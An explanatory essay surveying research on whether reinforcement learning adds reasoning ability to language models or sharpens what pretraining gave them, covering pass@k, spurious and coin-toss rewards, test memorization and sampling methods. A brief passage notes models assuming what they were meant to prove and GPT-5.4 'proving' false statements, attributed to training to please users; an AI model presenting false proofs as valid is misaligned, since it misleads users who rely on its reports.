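Even the first of these ceilings is not strict. In a 2023 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a page says that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. The writer may have started with 83 and 97 and multiplied them, but a network predicting what follows "8,051 is the product of" has to factor the number. The loss therefore favours abilities that the writer may not have had. This incentive doesn't guarantee that a network will learn them. It would be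 just as strong for a number whose two prime factors have hundreds of digits each, and no language model has learned to factor such numbers from predicting text.

At a live discussion between the two men, an attendee known as TJ proposed a higher ceiling, the "deductive closure" of human knowledge. This is everything that can be deduced by combining what people already know. Demski thought a model could approach it by memorising existing knowledge, using chain of thought to draw conclusions from it, and then drawing further conclusions from those.

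This is hardly a limit in mathematics, because every theorem that can be proved from the accepted axioms is already in their deductive closure, however surprising it is. The difficulty is finding the proofs. If there are 50 possible moves at each step, there are about 10³⁴ sequences of 20 moves. A model needs good judgement about which to try, and Benson-Tilsen doubted that it could learn this from text. Mathematicians such as Pólya and Hadamard wrote about how they made discoveries, but he considered them exceptions. Most published work gives the result and leaves out the false starts and small decisions that led to it.

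The experiments with corrected mistakes partly support him, since they show that false starts are valuable and that ordinary text lacks them. But they also show that a program can produce useful false starts, at least for school problems. In RLVR the model generates its own failed attempts, and the checker's verdicts add information that was not in the human text. Demski expected training on theorems to improve the tactics in a model's chain of thought, until further progress required the model to invent new abstractions for the problem at hand. Both men thought their disagreement probably depended on whether the data contains the important parts of human thinking in a form that such networks can learn.

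Demski also proposed an "inductive closure", which adds whatever a model can infer from examples. He cited an experiment in which models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the code for it. Benson-Tilsen thought the models had only attached a name to ideas they already had, whereas children largely form the concept of a chair themselves and then learn the word.

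Demski admitted that the models he had used often failed on material beyond the textbook. When he asked them to prove a new theorem, they tended to assume what they were supposed to prove. He suspected that training to satisfy the user was overriding what they had learned about valid proofs. Models have since become excellent at Olympiad proofs, which supports his view that the weakness was not fundamental. GPT-5.4's tendency to "prove" false statements suggests that he may also have been right about the cause.

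A test on computer code gives some support to each of them. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) set models 1,308 problems that required them to combine techniques from different areas, and 551 that banned the technique they would normally use. A solution scored well only if it both worked and differed from the standard ones. Larger models were much better at combining techniques but only slightly better at finding a way around a ban. Their solutions were also more often correct but less varied. Reasoning before answering helped mainly with the bans. This suggests that making models larger helps them use what is in the data, while exploring beyond it depends more on how they use their chain of thought. However, writing a different piece of code is much less demanding than forming a new mathematical concept.

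### OpenAI's record of its pretraining

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures showing how much its base models had improved at prediction since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Raschka (2026) describes a similar division in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, where pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training gives the model access to it.

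The figures are average losses on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI staff quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* say they like this test because the code is private, so the models can't have memorised it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes two straight lines that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. At the second rate, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, falls by 14% a year instead of 2%.

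The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's models went from failing most AIME problems to solving nearly all of them. If the figures are right, that improvement is hard to explain by better prediction, and most of it came from training after the base model and from longer chains of thought.

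The figures may be misleading, though, because GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the same code now takes 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts it as well as before will have about 5% higher loss per token, which could hide progress. Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubted this but noted that OpenAI had tested the models on only a small amount of code.

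An important change can also have little effect on the average loss. Suppose that better mathematical judgement matters at one token in 10,000 and reduces the loss there by 3. The average then falls by 0.0003, which is about five days of progress at the old rate.

The steep part has a fairly ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's record gives this some support. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years before. METR also now puts OpenAI's acceleration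 at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

Two broad indices of model capability show no matching acceleration. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use a long output, so scores can rise quickly while the base model's loss hardly changes, and the reverse. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the related point that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. According to Techkoll, he also says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased what models could do with almost no change in loss. Pachocki could accept this and say that reinforcement learning only made use of what the base models already had, which is close to the sharpening claim.

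## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or sharpens it

The best-known evidence against the sharpening claim comes from DeepSeek's R1-Zero model, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents as proof that reward alone can incentivize reasoning. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that imitating human solutions would limit the model to human methods.

### DeepSeek's experiment

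The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A short template contained instructions to give the reasoning first and then the answer. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for following this format, and neither reward depended on how it reasoned. GRPO compared 16 answers to each question. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers.

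Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also wrote much longer answers and increasingly checked its steps and tried alternatives. Partway through training, one version interrupted an algebra solution with "Wait, wait", announced an "aha moment" and went back over the problem. This looks a lot like what oofou predicted, that a useful habit would appear because it helps earn the reward.

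But the same paper gives reasons to doubt that the habit was new. The pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had also tried the method on smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and got no real improvement on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, these models tended to repeat themselves. They had the same incentive as the large model, so the incentive alone can't explain the large model's success.

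Size doesn't fully explain it either. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, reached 22.3% on the same contest after about 10,000 updates, while a version that Alibaba fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9%. DeepSeek chose this base model because it came out a month before o1 and so could not have learned long reasoning from the output of such models.

DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock it. This conclusion is consistent with the claim that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities a model already has.

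### Measuring what a model can solve at all

An average score can't show whether reinforcement learning adds ability or sharpens it. A base model that scores 15% may solve every problem 15% of the time, or it may solve 15% of the problems every time and never solve the rest. In the first case, training could raise the score to 78% just by making the model more reliable.

Researchers separate these cases with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. To estimate it, they sample n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then

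pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. In the invented batch for Natalia's problem, five of eight attempts reached 72. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight, and 3 of them pick two failures, so pass@2 is 25/28, or 89%. The formula uses every possible pair, which makes it less dependent on luck than drawing two answers and seeing whether either is right.

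A trained model can outscore its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, yet score lower when each gets 256 and one correct attempt is enough. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training makes the model use the method for the first problem much more often, which raises its success rate there to 60%. It then rarely uses the method that the second problem needs, and its success rate there falls to 0.01%. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 30% and the base model 6%. From 14 attempts onwards the base model is ahead, and with 256 it scores nearly 100% against 51%.

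### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for many pairs of models. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Other researchers had already trained a version of each with GRPO on GSM8K and a harder set called MATH. Yue and colleagues tested the pairs on six collections of problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem on the AIME and 128 on most of the larger collections.

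The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a collection with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared on programming problems and problems with pictures.

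The problems each model solved also support the claim that reinforcement learning sharpens existing ability. On the 2024 AIME, the smallest Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of them.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

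| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve shrank. After 150 training steps the loss was still less than a point, and three of the five other algorithms tested finished slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, all six did. These figures are good evidence that short training added almost nothing when the model was allowed many attempts, but only the longer runs show a clear loss.

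Part of the loss is forgetting. Xiang Yue, in *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, a set of slides from a different research group, reports that trained models failed 6% to 16% of the questions their base models had answered correctly. Models also solved some problems midway through training and failed them at the end. When his group spread 64 attempts over eight saved versions of a model instead of using only the last, the share of 2024 AIME problems solved rose by more than 19 percentage points. A pass@k score for the final model therefore leaves out some of what the model learned during reinforcement learning.

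Yue and colleagues also made a stronger claim, that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They tested this on two AIME problems by measuring the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers. It was low, as it is for text the base model tends to write itself. But perplexity averages over all the tokens, so a few very unlikely ones can barely raise it. If the base model gives ten tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1% each instead of nearly 100%, perplexity rises by less than 5%, but the solution becomes 10²⁰ times less likely.

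They attributed the limit to pretraining. Because of it, a base model's answers are sensible enough to earn some rewards, which random text would never do. But pretraining also keeps the samples close to what the model already does, and most samples that differ are nonsense that the training suppresses.

Distillation, or fine-tuning a model on the output of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from R1, and the distilled model beat the base model at every k, whereas a version trained by reinforcement learning did not. A network of this size can therefore have the extra ability, and the difficulty was in reaching it through reward. DeepSeek found a similar difference in a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 47% on the 2024 AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning and 73% after distillation. However,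 R1, which produced the solutions used to distill the Qwen model, had itself been trained partly by reward.

### Lucky guesses

A program that guesses AIME answers at random from 0 to 999 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. That is also its expected pass@k score at k = 1,024, the largest k in the study. A language model can score higher by ruling out implausible numbers.

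Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves to check the reasoning. They looked at AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, excluding those it could sometimes guess without writing any reasoning. The base model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The trained model did so for four of six.

Such checks are hard to do well. One solution they printed as a correct example concerns 900 residents who own various objects, and its answer, 73, is right. But the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both sums are 100 too small, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other.

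*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an answer only if the chain of thought is also correct. A smaller reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each chain three times, and the researchers checked many of the doubtful cases by hand. In one, the base model assumed a rhombus was a square and misplaced its centre, but still got the correct answer of 480.

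One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained on 17,000 mathematical problems. The base model caught up on plain pass@k, as in the earlier study, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 contest, which took place after Alibaba had collected the base model's training data, so the model could not have memorized the solutions.

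This is a good reply to the claim that base models always catch up, but it covers a narrow range of cases. On easier problem sets the difference was small, because the base model could solve most of the problems with sound reasoning, given enough attempts. On Minerva there was no improvement. When Wen and colleagues started from a distilled model instead of a base model, reinforcement learning extended the range of problems the model could solve in programming, but not clearly in mathematics. The results also depend on an AI judge, which could be biased toward the style of a model trained in a similar way.

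### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

It may seem odd that a checker that ignores the reasoning should improve it. Wen and colleagues proved a simple theorem about this. Let p be the probability that the model's reasoning on a problem is correct. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance after flawed reasoning. The average reward is then

μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

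Answers with correct reasoning earn α on average. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, their average weight in GRPO is

(α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ.

For answers with flawed reasoning, the average weight is −p(α − β)/σ. The update favours correct reasoning as long as α is greater than β, meaning that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. For example, if p is 10%, α is 90% and β is 20%, the average weights are 1.42 for correct reasoning and −0.16 for flawed reasoning.

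The theorem concerns averages, so a particular faulty method that reliably gives the right number can still spread. Wen and colleagues saw signs of this when they repeated the training. After 400 steps, the model got nearly every answer right on many of the training questions, but about 30% of its correct answers to a typical one of these questions still had faulty reasoning. When every answer in a group was correct, all of them received the same reward, so GRPO could not remove the faults.

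The theorem is also compatible with the sharpening claim. If p is zero, no group contains correct reasoning to reinforce, and the theorem does not show how learning could begin.

### Getting the gain without training

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, better sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* without any training, checker or answer key. They sampled whole solutions in proportion to p^α, where p here is the base model's probability for a solution and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

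Power sampling favours the likeliest complete solutions, whereas lowering the temperature (a common sampling setting) favours the likeliest tokens at each step. Suppose one opening step leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three different solutions with probabilities of 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of the steps, as a lower temperature can do, favours the second opening by 0.36 to 0.16. Power sampling takes account of where each step leads by squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions instead, which favours the first opening by 0.16 to 0.12.

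Nobody can compute p^α for every possible text, so the program revises a draft instead:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the two versions, correcting for how readily the model proposes each of them. It always keeps the new one if p^α favours it, and otherwise keeps it only some of the time.
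4. After several rounds of this, the model writes the next block.

The method nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on a programming test that the GRPO model had not been trained for. Its lead was large when each model had several attempts, because its answers remained varied. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that takes between a seventh and a fortieth of the time and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. Since these methods add no information about mathematics, the base models must already have had the ability to solve problems of this difficulty.

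However, power sampling favours solutions that are likely under the base model, while a reward favours correct ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, states the assumption connecting the two, which is that more probable solutions tend to be correct more often. On a hard problem, the most likely solution may be a common mistake. If it is three times as likely as the correct solution, power sampling with α = 4 makes it 81 times as likely, whereas a reward from a checker would favour the correct solution.

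### A few words that change the solution

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) compared several explanations of the gain from reinforcement learning on a single pair of models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its average score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then changed how the base model generated text and measured how much of the gain each change recovered.

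Power sampling recovered almost none of the gain from reinforcement learning. It improved the base model's score on MATH500 by two or three points, but on the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it did no better than always choosing the most likely token. It also made the long answers more repetitive, and the share that never reached a final answer nearly doubled.

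In the most successful test, both models processed the same text at every step. If they agreed on the likeliest next token, the program sampled from the base model. If they disagreed, it used the trained model's choice. They disagreed on about 4% of tokens, and substituting those tokens recovered 90% of the gain. Each substituted token affects everything the base model writes after it, and the solutions became almost twice as long.

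All of these mixed solutions began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, so Zhang and colleagues tested how much that word does by itself:

| How the text was generated | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's likeliest token at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% |
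| Trained model | 19.3% |

One word recovers about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, probably by steering the base model towards text in which people work through problems carefully. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Sophie Wang and others, which found that such a cue, taken from the training data, recovers much of the gain. But more than half of the gain depends on what the trained model generates later in the solution.

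Those later choices do more than add reminders to reflect. The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per solution, while the base model hardly ever did. But when a fixed rule made the base model write "Wait" after certain formulas, its score fell to 4.5%, and to 0.3% with the "Alright" opening as well. Most of the borrowed tokens in successful solutions were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were words such as "Wait". In one solution, the trained model supplied "Wait" just after the base model had added two numbers, and the next words were about not counting anything twice.

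So for this model, with solutions of at most 8,192 tokens, most of the gain does not come from a general preference for likely text, the opening word, or a fixed tendency to pause. The remaining explanation is many small choices that depend on the problem. The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where these choices occur. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that power sampling also changes the text mainly at uncertain points. The trained model does better because it more often chooses the right text at those points.

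"Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when", a 2025 paper by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues, describes this kind of change in its title. There is good evidence for the first half. Xiang Yue and colleagues searched pretraining text for phrases such as "Wait, actually" and "Does that make sense?", and found people using them in online discussions. The failure of the fixed rules supports the second half, since the same word helps in one place and ruins a solution in another. But most of the borrowed tokens had nothing to do with reflection, so timing may be only part of the explanation.

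Zhang and colleagues also gave each model 256 attempts per problem. The base model and the trained model both solved about 61% of the problems, consistent with the earlier pass@k results. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model is less likely to be. A model can apparently use most of what training taught without losing so much variety. The base model also gave more distinct final answers than the trained one, so it had more chances to guess correctly.

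### Is discovery just a lot of sharpening?

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even randomly chosen tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Saying that a solution was "already in the base model" therefore means little unless the number of attempts is given. At 1,024 attempts, it means roughly that the model finds the solution at least once in a thousand tries.

A solution that appears once in a billion samples is useless in practice. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, a user would need about 10 trillion tokens to find it, close to the amount of text in a large pretraining run, and would also have to recognize it among a billion others. If training makes the model produce that solution half the time, the user can solve a problem they could not practically solve before. Calling this "sharpening" is correct in a sense, but it makes the word cover almost anything a model could learn.

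Sharpening and discovery differ only in degree when measured by probability, but they differ more in how training produces them. During training, R1-Zero attempted each question about 26 times on average, so a solution that the base model finds once in 100 attempts has a fair chance of appearing and earning a reward. A solution that it finds once in a billion attempts can become common only if training on other questions makes it more likely.

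Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, think reinforcement learning can either add ability or sharpen it, depending on the conditions. It tends to just sharpen existing ability when solutions have to be short, the problems are narrow and the reward is 1 or 0. Once the model finds one successful solution, training makes it sample that solution more and more often. They note that even wrong or meaningless rewards have raised scores on easier tests, which suggests that these tests require little discovery.

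A model can make discoveries when it learns to chain skills it already has. Many models are better at checking a solution than at writing one. With room for a long chain of thought, the model can try something, notice that it is wrong and try again. Longer chains contain more attempts, so they succeed more often and earn more reward, and the model learns to produce longer chains.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its tries and always recognizes a wrong solution. Before training, it starts again after 5% of its failures, so about 10.5% of its complete answers end in a correct solution. If training raises the restart rate to 95%, the success rate rises to 69%. About one answer in 20 then contains at least 20 tries. The base model would write such an answer less than once in 10²⁵ samples, although it could already do every part of it.

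Yet this would not count as a new ability under pass@k, because the base model would almost certainly solve the same problem within 256 separate attempts when each is checked against an answer key. A user with an unsolved problem has no answer key, so a model that can find its own mistakes is far more useful to them than one that produces a correct answer among 255 wrong ones. Chaining attempts raises pass@k only when later attempts build on earlier ones, for example by repairing a proof that was nearly right.

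Setlur and Kumar also report a case that counts as discovery by this measure. In earlier work, they compared rewarding only the final answer with also rewarding steps that made progress. Training with progress rewards let the model solve many of the hard problems that a fine-tuned model had failed in all 256 attempts, while training with answer rewards alone rarely helped with them.

How much the base model can already do also matters. Xiang Yue suggests that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability on tasks the base model handles well, and has the best chance of discovering something on tasks it can partly solve. For tasks it can hardly do, he proposes more pretraining on the missing knowledge, or solutions from outside the model. School problems and older competition problems are common in pretraining text, so reinforcement learning has the least left to discover on the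 tests where base models catch up most easily.

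## When scores rise although the reward has not taught reasoning

In June 2025, researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems and let a coin toss decide which of its answers earned a reward. The model's score on a standard test rose by 21 percentage points. A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the reward can't have taught the model any. A higher score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the reward improved the model's reasoning, unless researchers have ruled out other causes.

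### Rewards for wrong answers and coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen that specializes in mathematics. They kept the training method the same and changed the rule for giving a reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500. These are the gains after 300 steps:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
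|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI responded very differently. Rewarding correct answers still raised their scores, but rewarding wrong answers or assigning rewards by coin toss mostly had no effect or lowered them.

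The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and 10.2 from rewards decided by coin toss. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

At the time, many researchers tested new kinds of reward only on Qwen models. If rewarding answers at random raises a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21 points, a new reward that raises it by 20 may not have taught the model anything.

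### How a coin toss can strengthen a habit

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions and, because it couldn't run the code, made up the output. Even so, it got 60.9% of problems right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the score from 49.4% to 59.5%, nearly half the actual gain.

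They also made Qwen2.5-Math begin every solution with a statement that it would use Python. This raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. Writing code helps only if the model is good at it, which Qwen2.5-Math apparently was after pretraining.

It is harder to explain why a coin-toss reward would encourage code. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so a solution with code is as likely to get a negative weight as a positive one. A correct answer is also as likely to be penalized as rewarded, so the reward does not favor correctness either.

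Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on how far one batch of answers can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, it could work like this:

1. The model writes a batch of answers, and the trainer records the probability of each token. It then makes several small updates using the same batch.
2. Once a token's probability is more than 20% above the recorded value, positive weights no longer raise it, but negative weights can still lower it.
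3. Once the probability is more than 20% below the recorded value, negative weights no longer lower it, but positive weights can still raise it.
4. A token that starts at 5% reaches its upper limit at 6%. A token that starts at 85% would reach it at 102%, which is impossible, so only the lower limit, at 68%, ever affects it.
5. Over many batches, common tokens are therefore protected from falling without being held back from rising. A model that usually starts a program ends up almost always starting one.

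When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared, although some runs still improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got different results in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-toss rewards, it often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was about 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. This calculation is less convincing than the runs, because random pushes partly cancel out while a bias adds up. If clipping always pushed in the same direction, its total effect would overtake that of random pushes 17 times as large after about 290 updates.

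Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a strong model, because more of the answers they accidentally reinforce are correct. But in their formula, the average damage exactly cancels the useful signal that correct rewards would have provided, so the average signal is zero for strong and weak models alike. The formula can explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less during training, but not why it rises.

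### Whether Qwen had memorized the test

A simpler explanation is that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models only the beginning of each problem. One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Shown only the words before "it true that", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, then solved it correctly, getting 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors.

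Qwen2.5-Math-7B had almost certainly memorized much of MATH-500. Given only the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them and gave the correct answer for 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, Qwen could not complete the text of any question and answered 2% correctly, much like Llama. Qwen also reproduced the rest of 6 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, but none from 2025.

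Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's starting score was misleadingly low. The usual test puts each problem in a chat format unfamiliar to the base model. When they removed the format, the base model did about as well as it did after training with random rewards. Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from adapting to the format.

To test rewards on problems that Qwen could not have memorized, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often have many decimal places, so an exact match would almost never happen. They gave partial credit instead:

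r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1),

where a is the model's answer and b the correct one. (A tiny number added to |b| prevents division by zero.) If the correct answer is 8, an answer of 8.5 earns 0.72.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 arithmetic expressions and tested it on 300 others, with separate runs for expressions that took 5 and 10 steps to calculate. When the rewards were correct, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of its 16 attempts before training. When the rewards were random, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. When worse answers earned more reward, performance collapsed.

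This is good evidence that correct rewards can have an effect that random rewards can't. It is weaker evidence that memorization caused the gains on MATH-500, because the new problems also differ in other ways. They are long decimal calculations with no story or geometry, and the training used partial credit. A habit that helps on competition problems might not help with these, even if the model had memorized nothing.

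Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers in a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained with uninformative rewards. They tested the model on 128 MATH-500 problems that it had got wrong before this training and right afterwards. Whenever a detector found signs of recall, they halved the activity of 50 neurons. The detector found such signs on 79 of the problems, and 19 of the correct answers became wrong. It found none on the problems from the 2025 AIME or LiveMathBench.

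So at least 15% of the new successes depended on these neurons. The other 109 answers stayed correct, either because other parts of the network also store the memorized solutions or because the model worked them out. Yan and colleagues also saw a small gain on LiveMathBench, where the same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attributed this gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

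### Whether both explanations can be true

Memorization explains why uninformative rewards raised scores on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME but hardly at all on the 2025 AIME. Writing code is a useful habit for the model, which explains why telling it to write Python raised its score without any training. Memorization and the coding habit may be connected. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math could handle new numbers in a familiar problem but stopped writing code when they retold the problem as a different story. Its pretraining text probably included many similar problems solved with code. If so, writing code may help the model recall them.

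Neither explanation requires every gain to come from memory, and Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, showed that some do not. They generated new school problems in the style of GSM8K and trained copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its development:

- After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards and coin tosses both raised the score by about half a point on average.
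- After 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points, from 2.5%, while coin tosses added only 4.3.
- After another 5 billion tokens of carefully selected text, coin tosses raised it by 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

The last gain came mainly from four of eight runs, which reached between 59% and 77.5%. Coin tosses were also unreliable at later points in OLMo's training. Across twelve saved versions, their average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

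Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The best result is flattering, because picking out that run required knowing the correct answers. Still, the model had no questions to learn from and no information about which answers were right, so the training must have improved its use of an ability it already had.

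Memory and habit may therefore both contribute to Qwen's 21 points, but how much each contributes is unknown. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

All the explanations support the sharpening claim for coin-toss rewards, since each traces the gain to something the model already had from pretraining. It would be a mistake to extend the claim to correct rewards, which raised scores 18 times as much as coin tosses did on OLMo after 3.9 trillion tokens of pretraining.

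### Why correct rewards help some models more

Mao and colleagues found two saved versions of OLMo that both solved 3.5% of the new school problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other. A model's score before training is therefore a poor guide to how much it will learn.

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues studied a similar difference in early 2025, using Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Both models learned Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both started with low scores, but after the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

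The researchers looked for four habits in the models' solutions: checking a result, backtracking after a mistake, setting smaller goals, and working backwards from the target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 6 and 8 and the target is 30. A player might multiply 6 by 8, subtract 3 and get 45, then check the result, see that it is too large, and backtrack to try 3 times 8, plus 6. Qwen already showed such habits before the training, whereas Llama rarely did.

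Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of solutions that contained these habits. With the same reinforcement learning, Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, while equally long examples of meaningless filler did not help. Llama also caught up after more pretraining on mathematical text selected and rewritten to contain more of the habits.

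This experiment directly supports the reachability condition. Both models had the same incentive to check their work, and the fine-tuned Llama showed that a network of its size could do it, but the original Llama checked too rarely for the reward to reinforce the habit. The result also gives some reason to doubt oofou's prediction, because a useful habit did not emerge by itself within this amount of training. However, Countdown is a narrow game in which checking and backtracking are unusually helpful, and other kinds of mathematics may depend on other habits.

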